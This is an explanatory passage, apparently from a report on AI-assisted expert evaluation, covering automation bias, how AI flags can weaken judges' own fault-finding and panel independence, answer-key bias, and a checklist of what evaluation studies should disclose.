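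An assistant like this is useful only if the judge notices when it is wrong. *EduPanel* (2026), a study of an AI judge for teaching videos, planted errors in the AI's output and asked experts how far they agreed with it. The experts caught 44% of the planted errors and objected to 10% of the correct outputs. On items with a planted error, the AI misdirected 17% of the revised ratings. On correct items, experts made good use of its advice in 16% of ratings. These two percentages have different bases, so one can't be subtracted from the other, but the AI's help clearly did some harm as well as good.

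*Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises earlier research on *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on an automated aid. People follow the aid's bad advice and overlook problems it didn't flag. The second error is probably harder to prevent, because nothing on the screen prompts people to look again.

Suppose that judges working alone find 30% of the faults in a set of papers. An assistant flags 60% of the faults, and the judges accept 80% of those flags. But the judges now read less closely and find only 10% of the faults that the assistant missed. Together they find 52% (0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.1). Now suppose the papers come from a similar model with the same blind spots, so the assistant flags only 10% of the faults. The judges then find 17% (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.1), less than the 30% they would find without help.

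If the judges make their usual effort and write down their own findings before seeing the assistant's, they find about 64% of the faults in the first case and 36% in the second. This assumes that the assistant is as likely to spot the faults the judges missed as any others. *Trusting the Tool* cites evidence that deciding first reduces over-reliance, and scoring a work before learning its origin applies the same idea. Having the assistant explain its findings is a less dependable way to reduce over-reliance, because explanations can increase it unless the judge can check them easily.

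An AI assistant can also make a panel less independent. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) reports a feasibility study in which a detailed AI critique was broad but influenced which issues people paid attention to. Three referees who read the same critique may all discuss its four points and miss a fifth that it left out. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) warns that opinions could converge in this way even with people in charge, and says that user studies are still needed to find out whether reviewers catch AI errors or pass them on.

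A more cautious option is to let AI comment on the review instead of the paper. The ICLR conference tried this in 2025 with a system that looked for vague comments, misunderstandings and unprofessional remarks after reviewers had formed their own opinions. Tone may matter too. *What happens when reviewers receive AI feedback in their reviews?* (2026) cites research suggesting that people often respond better to optional suggestions than to corrections.

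Anyone testing such an assistant needs an answer key that doesn't share its mistakes. *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (2026) explains that if the labels in a collection of medical images systematically leave out certain findings, a model trained on them will miss those findings too. When the same labels serve as the answer key, a radiologist who goes along with the model's mistake appears to be right, and one who correctly disagrees appears to be wrong. The test therefore overstates how much the AI helps and doesn't detect over-reliance on it.

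### What to disclose

Readers can't judge an evaluation if they don't know how the researchers ran it. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* complains that studies often leave out even the model version, the prompts and the settings. A report on expert judgments of AI work should give at least the following:

- the exact claim, whether the researchers fixed it before the judging began, and who paid for the work
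- the AI system's version, prompts and tools, how many tasks it attempted, and how anyone chose among its results
- who the judges were, how long they spent on each item, and what they could see, including code or data
- whose work the AI system was up against, and how the scoring treated ties
- what the judges knew about origin, and how often they guessed it correctly
- how many seeded faulty items the judges caught, and how many sound ones they rejected
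- how far the judges agreed, how often they missed the same faults, and how the researchers combined their verdicts
- any rewriting of the items and any AI help for the judges
- which results a program, a repeated experiment or a proof checker confirmed, and exactly what it confirmed
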